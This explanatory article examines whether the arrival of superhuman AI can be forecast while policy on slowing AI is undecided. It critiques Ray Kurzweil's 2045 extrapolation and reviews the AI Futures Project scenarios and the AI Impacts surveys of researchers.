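# Can the arrival of superhuman AI by mid-century be forecast while policy is undecided?

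## Narrow, general and superhuman AI, and what a forecast assumes about policy

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when computer systems will reach a stated level of ability. Most attention goes to two levels, one where a single system can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as people, and one where it does that work far better than anyone. Dates for the second vary widely. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2045, while some forecasters in late 2026 say 2027. Governments and companies have not decided whether to slow AI development, steer it or speed it up, and their decision could move the date by years.

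In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, gave two dates for superintelligence. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the US and Chinese governments agree to hold it back. When the group announced the story, it wrote that superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the governments had not acted. The 2040 date is something to aim for, since the group calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". It gave the 2030 date because a concrete story needs a definite timeline, so neither year is quite a forecast. The group actually expected that AI companies would probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years.

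### Three levels of ability

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. AlphaGo plays the board game Go and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Both do this better than any human, but neither can write a letter. General AI, usually called AGI, is a system about as good as skilled people at most or all intellectual work. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is a system much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

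Forecasters do not all use these definitions, and the differences are large enough to change the date they forecast. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival versions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI reaches AGI once its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the bar for AGI at the median human on most cognitive tasks, well below "skilled people".

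Their bar for superintelligence, by contrast, is very high. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this restriction, the threshold would rise as people acquired better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. A system could outdo every individual expert and still fall well short of this standard.

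An AI system may also be far above human level at one task and below it at another, a pattern researchers call "jagged". GPT-4 (a 2023 model) scored 27% and GPT-5 (a 2025 model) scored 57% on one ten-part measure of general ability, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Models of that period did well at mathematics, reading and writing, but badly at speed and at storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it is still hard to sum up such uneven ability in one word.

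Several schemes measure how capable and how general an AI system is. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades a system by the share of skilled adults it matches: half for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso", and everyone for "superhuman". It has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees of generality instead. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose replacing the single grade with tests of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. They would compare the system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system could beat the median adult on nine faculties and fail on the tenth, and Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with at least some real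 work.

If AGI requires competence at everything, its date depends on whichever ability AI acquires last. By then, AI will have been superhuman at many other things for years, as Genewein and colleagues also expect of the first AGI. The step from general to superhuman AI may therefore be short or hard to see.

By December 2026, AI systems were far beyond human level in some areas. That year, OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", or become infinite, within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues list both that proof and a more everyday feat from the same year, in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. There is also evidence that AI now speeds up its own development. In November, METR, a nonprofit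 that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the developer Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Two people who agree on a definition may still be forecasting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Capability comes when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built the ability into widely used products and routines. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs,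 security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

The stages can be decades apart. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The comparison may mislead for software, which companies can distribute almost instantly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable systems might also help with their own deployment. Still, Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

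*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter essay on the forecasts of that November, lists other events that people put dates on. One that matters especially for policy is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. This point may not coincide with any of RAND's stages, and a government that waited for measurable social effects could act too late.

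### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. In its full form it gives a probability for each year, and some probability that the milestone never comes. Here is an invented example for superhuman AI:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
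| 2031–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2100 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

This forecaster's median date is 2030, which means they think arrival by then is as likely as not. The most likely single year is 2028, and the middle 80% of the forecast runs from the end of 2027 to 2100. A newspaper could report any of these as "the forecast", and they would make very different stories.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, was misunderstood in a similar way. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note in November 2025 to clear up the misunderstanding. Timelines are usually skewed like this because AGI can arrive only a little earlier than expected but much later.

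Forecasters who report only a median tend to leave out the bottom row of the table, which covers technical dead ends, a lasting ban and the collapse of the industry. A forecaster who gives "never" more than 50% has no median date, so a summary of medians must account for such forecasters separately, or it will omit the most sceptical ones with no sign that they are missing.

Median forecasts also change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The term means AI good enough that an AGI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Forecasters should revise when evidence arrives, but such shifts are a reason to look at a forecast's spread before its median. Genewein and colleagues argue that when growth is exponential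 or faster, small errors in the growth rate compound until the median may be of little use for decisions.

### Policy in a forecast

The probabilities in a timeline depend on what people do, and above all on whether there is a slowdown, meaning a deliberate delay of frontier AI development by law, treaty or agreement among companies. A forecaster can deal with this in three ways.

One way to forecast superhuman AI while policy is undecided is to leave policy out. Some forecasters do so openly. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By this they mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without it. Their forecast is policy-conditional, meaning that it holds only if a stated policy is, or is not, adopted.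 In the same post they call for the industry to pause. If it did, and no such system appeared in 2027, nobody could score the forecast as right or wrong. Other forecasters extend a trend without stating the condition, which is worse, because readers will take the result for a prediction of what will happen.

Another way is to fold policy into a single forecast. The forecasting website Metaculus asks its users when AGI will arrive, and their answers are meant to account for every possibility, including treaties and bans. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, for a milestone less demanding than many definitions of AGI. The median alone doesn't show how much of that fall reflects better technology and how much reflects a lower expectation of regulation.

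A little arithmetic shows why. Write *q* for the chance of a slowdown. Then:

chance by 2035 = *q* × (chance by 2035 with a slowdown) + (1 − *q*) × (chance by 2035 without one)

Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 50%, the overall chance of arrival by 2035 is 45%. It rises to 66% if the chance of a slowdown is 20%, and falls to 24% if it is 80%. A second forecaster might also arrive at 45% by thinking that a slowdown is impossible but the technology is hard. The two forecasts match, but the forecasters disagree about how likely a slowdown is and how hard the technology is, both of which a legislator would want to know. A median arrival date can mislead in a similar way. If superhuman AI would arrive close to 2030 without a slowdown and close to 2040 with one, and the two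 cases are equally likely, the median may fall in the mid-2030s, when arrival is unlikely in either case.

The remaining option is to make a separate forecast for each policy. The AI Futures Project does this in *AI 2040*, which compares its preferred Plan A with four other ways the United States might respond, or fail to. The project does not predict that governments will adopt Plan A, but it does regard its description of what would follow adoption as a prediction. Separate forecasts keep technical judgement apart from political judgement, but they give no overall date until someone assigns a probability to each policy.

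### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether anyone can forecast superhuman AI often run together three questions that can have different answers.

If policy is held fixed, the date superhuman AI arrives depends on technology, money and the pace of research, and people who share an assumption about policy still disagree about it. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that at a little under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody acts. Their forecasts differ by about a year, for reasons unrelated to politics.

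Forecasting the policy would require evidence from elections, negotiations and past attempts to restrain a technology. The forecaster has to judge whether a slowdown will be adopted, when it will start, how well it will work and how long it will last. In *AI 2040*, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029, and it delays superintelligence by about a decade. An agreement signed the same year that collapsed in 2031 might delay it very little.

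Which forecast is useful before policy is decided depends on who is using it. A pension fund cannot set policy, so it needs the all-in timeline, however uncertain. A legislature deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs a separate forecast for each policy, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, because the all-in timeline already includes a guess about how the legislature will vote. A date that assumes no slowdown can be valuable for that vote even if it never comes true, because it estimates how long the legislature has to decide.

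## Extrapolating computing trends: Kurzweil's date of 2045

Trend extrapolation is the simplest way to put a date on superhuman AI. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, estimates how much of it the milestone requires, and extends the curve to that level. Kurzweil has done this for decades with the amount of computing a dollar buys. He predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, when he expects people to merge with far more capable machines, by 2045.

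### What happens in 2029 and in 2045

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and predicts what he calls the Singularity for 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes this as the point where technical progress becomes too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow. He predicts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote.

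Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a claim about the total computing power of new machines, and the first superhuman system would come much earlier. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that a computer at human level will "necessarily soar past it", because machines run faster than neurons and can copy skills to one another. On that reasoning, superintelligence should follow soon after 2029. The 2045 date therefore isn't comparable with a 2027 forecast for superhuman AI, and the gap between them doesn't show that Kurzweil is more cautious.

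Kurzweil has kept the date but now describes the event differently. He published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. That June, he said in Science Friday's interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that 2045 basically means people will extend their thinking into the cloud through a brain-computer interface. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) quotes him as expecting full merger with AI by 2045 and a millionfold expansion of intelligence. In September 2026, the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still held to both dates and to the millionfold figure.

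The billion figure compares a year's output of machines with all of humanity, while the million figure compares an enhanced person with an ordinary one. Either prediction could come true without the other. Merging people with machines also depends on medical regulators and on whether people want it, and computer price trends don't measure either.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory is that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress speeds up. To test it on computing, he plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies speed by the same amount. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on this scale, but his line curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950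 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

The trend continued as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Kurzweil holds that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and that a new one takes over as the old one flattens. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

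*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book, puts the theory into equations. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *t* time. The *c*'s are constants:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Together the equations make both grow exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. To get the upward curve, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumes that these also grow exponentially:

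*N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

In Kurzweil's model, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, which he calls double exponential growth. The result is enormous but always finite, so the equations have no special point in 2045 or any other year. The appendix also considers equations that reach infinity on a definite date, but Kurzweil sets them aside because matter and energy appear to be finite. The date of the Singularity must therefore come from a threshold he chose.

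### From the curve to 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument from the book. The steps are these:

1. Kurzweil puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). Ten billion brains make 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The world spends $10¹², a trillion dollars, on computing each year. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so a year's new machines supply 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
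3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. With the same spending, a year's new machines supply 10³⁵.
4. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives 10⁹, the billion in the prediction.

The multiplication is correct, but its inputs are questionable, starting with the billion. Once $1,000 buys as much computation as all human brains perform, the ratio of machine to human computation equals the year's computing budget divided by $1,000. AI Impacts saw no reason why reaching a ratio of a billion in 2045 should transform the world if matching humanity's computation in the early 2030s would not. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published on the book's twentieth anniversary, similarly objects that Kurzweil never explains why he chose a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

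The book's figures also disagree with one another. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* fits this formula to the twentieth-century data, where *S* is calculations per second for $1,000:

*S* = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The appendix's projection reaches 10²⁶ around 2049. For 2045 it gives about 10²⁴·⁴, roughly a fortieth of what the argument needs. For 2031 it gives nearly 10¹⁹, far more than the 10¹⁷ in step 2. Also according to the appendix, the world already spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing in 2005, whereas the main argument starts from $100 billion and reaches a trillion only in 2030. These discrepancies would be tolerable in a forecast of "the 2040s", but they are too large for a forecast of a single year.

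None of the four steps mentions software. Kurzweil acknowledges elsewhere in the book that hardware alone isn't enough, and he expected neuroscience to supply the rest. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, so he thought researchers would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and could borrow the brain's methods. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this progress into years to compare it with the hardware. In 2001 Kurzweil had also sketched another route, in which engineers train neural networks to understand language and then have them read the world's literature. He found copying the brain "the most compelling scenario", but AI companies built today's systems by a method much closer to having neural networks read.

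### What moves the date

Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2031 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 14 years, or one every 5.6 months. Kurzweil's own data showed no growth that fast, and his formula gives a doubling about every nine months over the same years. He allowed that special-purpose chips might reach a thousand times the 10¹⁷ figure by the early 2030s, which would lengthen the required doubling time to a little over eight months.

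The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row the starting point changes as well.

| Assumption | Year the ratio is reached |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's figures | 2045 |
| Spending of $100 billion a year, a tenth of his figure | 2046–47 |
| A brain that performs 10¹⁹ calculations a second | about 2050 |
| A threshold of a million instead of a billion | about 2040 |
| Computing per dollar doubles every 12 months from 2031 | about 2061 |
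| Computing per dollar doubles every 18.6 months from its measured level in 2023 | about 2084 |

Kurzweil has always maintained that errors of several orders of magnitude shift his dates by only a few years. That is true on his curve, where a tenfold error in spending shifts the date by about 19 months, but only because the curve is so steep. If computing per dollar doubles every 18.6 months, the same error shifts the date by five years. The doubling time matters more than everything else in the calculation, and unlike the power of the brain, it can be measured.

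### What computers have done since

In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil said that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought 0.000007 calculations a second in 1939 and 135 billion on the latest machine in his series. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but his two figures give about 19 quadrillionfold. *Halfway to the Singularity* identifies the latest machine as a Google AI chip from 2023. Kurzweil's two figures therefore amount to 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 18.6 months on average.

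Kurzweil also called the chart "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time. His 2005 derivation of the 2045 date requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so it fails if his 2024 description is right.

According to the formula, $1,000 should already have bought 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023, but it bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴, roughly 75 times fewer. The kind of chip doesn't explain the shortfall, because Kurzweil's projections assumed the simple calculations that neural networks use, and the Google chip specialises in those.

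If the 84-year average continues, $1,000 will buy about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2045. A trillion dollars would then buy 25 times the capacity of all human brains, far short of a billion times. Closing that gap by spending more would take about $40 quintillion a year, hundreds of thousands of times the world's economic output. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives a lower figure for 2045, only 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ for $1,000. That would mean a doubling every three and a half to eight years, a sharp slowdown from the past, and the essay doesn't show how the figure was calculated.

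The same essay cites one independent set of figures that once favoured Kurzweil. In 2011, two researchers, Hilbert and López, estimated that humanity's total computing capacity had grown 42-fold, then 81-fold, then 130-fold over successive seven-year periods from 1986 to 2007. Extending that acceleration leads to about 10³⁵ in the mid-2040s. But this means projecting a 21-year trend, based mostly on personal computers, nearly four decades forward, and computing per dollar has since fallen well behind that trend.

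Superhuman AI could still make the billionfold figure achievable by finding much better ways to make computers, and Kurzweil expects machines to improve their own design in this way. But the date would then depend on when superhuman AI arrives and what people let it do, and the trend in past prices would be a poor guide to either.

### Wars, depressions and deliberate limits

Kurzweil presents 2045 as an unconditional forecast, with no allowance for policy, because he thinks politics barely affects the trend in computing. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, argued in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009) that the price of computing kept falling at its own pace through a century of wars, recessions and political unrest. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* treats even the Great Depression as a weak cycle on top of the underlying growth, after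 which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. Kurzweil compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour the laws of thermodynamics predict very well even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He thinks the overall trend in technology is similarly predictable, even though nobody can say which company or design will win.

Kurzweil's chart is good evidence that computing has kept advancing through disasters that were not aimed at it. But a depression is not an attempt to restrict computing, and a war can lead governments to fund it. For example, one machine on Kurzweil's list is a codebreaking device that the British government funded to help it fight the Second World War. The chart contains no case where the major powers tried together to hold computing back, so it cannot show that they would fail.

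Kurzweil's data would also hide smaller attempts to restrict computing, because he plots the leading machines wherever they were built. If one country had restricted its computer industry while others carried on, the chart would look the same. This is a fair argument against a limit that one country adopts alone, but it has little bearing on one that all the leading countries adopt.

The comparison with a gas fails at the same point. Thermodynamics predicts the pressure of a gas at a given temperature and volume, but not whether someone will cool it. Unlike molecules, companies can also agree to slow down or obey a law that requires it. Some in the industry have described Moore's law as a set of "expectations and goals", which people could revise, though Kurzweil thinks it has a deeper cause.

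In Kurzweil's own equations, an effective limit on computing spending would slow or stop progress. The equations represent this spending as *N*, which he assumes will grow exponentially forever. If a treaty froze *N*, the doubling time would stop shrinking. If it halved *N*, knowledge would grow at half the rate, and if spending stopped, so would progress. Whether governments could agree on such a limit and enforce it is a political question, and past computer prices are hardly evidence about it.

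A slowdown in AI development might not show up on the chart. Governments could restrict which AI systems companies develop without restricting the chip industry. Computing would then keep getting cheaper, but superhuman AI would arrive later.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised the question of a deliberate limit before Kurzweil published his 2045 date. He had become alarmed partly through conversations with Kurzweil. He argued in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics threaten human survival because their products could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but with these technologies knowledge alone might be enough for mass destruction.

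Joy considered escaping into space but rejected it because it would not help those left behind. He also rejected building defensive shields, which he thought would be about as dangerous as the threat. That left relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally. It reasoned that they were hard to create but easy to copy, so it would be safer not to create them. A treaty against them followed in 1972, and one against chemical weapons in 1993.

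Joy acknowledged that this would be difficult. He described how plans for international control of atomic energy collapsed after 1945, and he thought the new technologies would be harder to control because companies were developing them for profit. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work across whole industries, on an unprecedented scale.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real but rejected giving up a broad field of technology as the remedy. He argued that this would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases, and would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that competed with others. He also considered it impractical, because nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller things, which thousands of projects pursue for different reasons. Finally, he expected a ban to drive the work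 underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

Kurzweil did support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building nanotechnology that can replicate in a natural environment. He also wanted regulators to oversee the work. He and Joy agreed that people can decline to build particular things, but disagreed about how much people could give up.

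As Kurzweil expected, no government has since renounced any of these fields wholesale, so his claim that doing so would backfire remains untested. His best argument is about competition, and Joy partly concedes it. Unlike biological weapons, AI has many customers. But the argument applies to renouncing a field alone, and an agreement that bound all the main competitors would largely answer it.

The argument that a ban would push development underground is weaker. It fits biotechnology, where a small laboratory can do a lot of harm, better than a technology that depends on enormous purchases of computing power. It is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own law. Secret groups cannot spend a trillion dollars a year, so pushing development underground would slow it, even if those who continued were less careful.

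Joy's precedent doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows only that governments will sometimes give up a technology they see as a liability. Some governments might see superhuman AI that way, but others might see it as a decisive advantage.

In later years Kurzweil has talked about policy mainly as a way to make AI safer. He told Science Friday that AI needs some more guidelines and that fear of legal liability already makes companies careful. He did not suggest that guidelines or liability would change his dates.

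### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's supporters often say that 86% of his predictions have come true. The figure comes from his own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (The Kurzweil Library, 2010), which covered his past forecasts, including 147 that he had made for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (Diamandis, 2026) repeats the figure in a newsletter that invites readers to an event with Kurzweil. Diamandis and Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University.

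Other people who marked the same book were less generous. Volunteers from LessWrong, an internet forum focused on AI, checked 172 of its claims about 2009. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that they rated 42% true, 46% false and 12% too vague to judge. Part of the gap comes from interpretation. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post that reported the exercise, one reader noted that outsiders who misunderstand a prediction will usually mark it false. A vague prediction leaves more room for a charitable reading, and its author is the person most likely to give it one. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found the predictions hard to score.

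Stuart Armstrong, who organised the LessWrong assessment, also co-wrote *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which used Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of five case studies. He later ran a second assessment, of the book's predictions for 2019. He split the predictions into 105 statements and called for volunteers, 34 of whom returned ratings. They rated the statements against the state of the world in 2019, on a five-point scale from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle. Twenty-four volunteers rated all 105 statements, and the full group made 3,078 judgements.

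Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were much less accurate than those for 2009. Volunteers rated about 24% of them true or mostly true and 67% false or mostly false. They were unanimous about five statements, all marked false and all about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people. Kurzweil did best with the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue, and nearly as well with one about encryption and the loss of privacy.

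These volunteers were not a random sample, and nobody tested a rival forecaster's predictions the same way. Armstrong suspected that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been much worse. Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he often predicted the right developments too early.

Two of the failures show how policy can affect a forecast. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. The technology existed, but people preferred to meet in person. Both predictions more or less came true within months when the pandemic closed schools and offices in 2020, a date that no trend in computing would have given.

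### The 2029 forecast

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has aged far better than most others. He made it in 1999, and he told Science Friday that the average guess at a Stanford conference on the subject was a hundred years. The Metaculus median has since come within a few years of his date, and some forecasters now expect even superhuman AI before 2029. When the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in October 2026, he joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years off (Quiggin 2026, *The Singularity has been postponed*). Whatever else is wrong with Kurzweil's dates, he has not pushed them back, and 2029, which was 30 years away when he announced it, is now three years away.

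He has not moved it forward either. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on a 2026 podcast as saying that people "really won't be convinced in 2026" but might be in 2027 or 2028. That depends largely on the standard they apply. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the two agreed on detailed rules. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a human in conversation. Kurzweil also describes the 2029 milestone as a computer that can do anything a human can do, and a system could pass the Turing test without meeting that standard.

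It is less clear that the method deserves the credit. The book predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020, or 2023 in the appendix, but it did not by either date. AI companies got around this by spending vastly more than $1,000 on each system. Kurzweil also lowered the requirement, saying in 2024 that human-level AI needed about a trillion calculations a second, ten thousand times less than the 10¹⁶ in the 2005 book. Perhaps he meant a trillion for each dollar, as on his chart, in which case $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ and the reduction is only tenfold. Either way, he kept the same year after changing the requirement, which suggests that the year never depended very closely on the calculation.

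If policy slowed AI development and 2029 passed without human-level AI, Kurzweil could say that the technology had been on schedule, but he would also have to accept that policy can change the date.

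## Surveys and panels of experts and forecasters

Kurzweil's dates depend on his own choice of trend, whereas a survey pools the judgement of many people, who can consider software, money and talent as well as the price of computing. They can also consider politics, but only if the organisers let them, and the organisers of the best-known surveys have given quite different instructions on this.

### AI researchers in 2023

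The most quoted survey dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a journal in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). The journal date makes the survey look newer than it is, since the respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of the models of the past three years.

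Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The pooled forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. This milestone lies between AGI and superintelligence.

Some respondents also estimated how soon AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions after reaching the first milestone. Their median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. The 2047 date is therefore the researchers' forecast for the first milestone, not for superintelligence. Even if machines reached that milestone in 2047, the typical researcher would put the chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2049 at only 10%. The respondents gave roughly even odds to the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and technical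 progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that a 15% response rate does not make the survey worthless. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid participants, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The biases that AI Impacts could measure were small. Researchers who had studied in Asia were a little less likely to reply and expected the milestone about 11 years sooner than the others, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace still wants readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

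The date also depends on how the organisers process the answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set and then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which is not the same as the middle respondent's date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. After the 2022 survey was published, small changes to the code and data cleaning moved its date from 2059 to 2060.

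The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's forecast reached 50% in 2040, after 17 years, and the second group's in 2057, after 34 years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

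### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A smaller group of 774 respondents answered a similar question about when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. They forecast a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The second group may have been influenced by having just thought about particular jobs. They had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Specific jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. The jobs they most often named as the last to be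 automated were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

Respondents may also have read the questions differently. Some may have counted physical work under jobs but not under tasks. The organisers told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", but some may still have assumed that employers would actually have to adopt the machines.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

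Respondents to the 2022 survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in about 14 months. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The later survey drew on more conferences and journals, but researchers from the original venues and the added ones held similar opinions, so the change probably reflects events between the two surveys, including the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

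Over a longer period, the date has varied. Bostrom and Müller (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that respondents to their 2012–2013 survey put even odds at around 2040 to 2050. They had urged the hundred most-cited people in the field to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". A decade later, after enormous technical progress, researchers gave much the same date.

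Forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered in 2016. This group's forecast for the milestone moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076, even though the technology had advanced in the three years between surveys. Researchers who had not taken part before said 2060. Forecasts that change this much are sensitive to recent news, and the next survey will probably give a different year.

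AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers for a newer edition in late 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But that survey too is now two years old, and most of the progress that might have changed the respondents' minds came afterwards.

### "Without major negative disruption"

The 2047 forecast is conditional, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A treaty that stopped frontier AI development for ten years would be a major disruption to scientific activity, so a researcher who thought such a treaty likely had to set that belief aside when answering.

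The clause applies more clearly to a war or an economic collapse than to a regulation. A researcher who favoured a pause might not have regarded it as "negative", and few would call a two-month wait for safety tests "major". Respondents could therefore include mild regulation or leave it out, and their answers do not show which they did.

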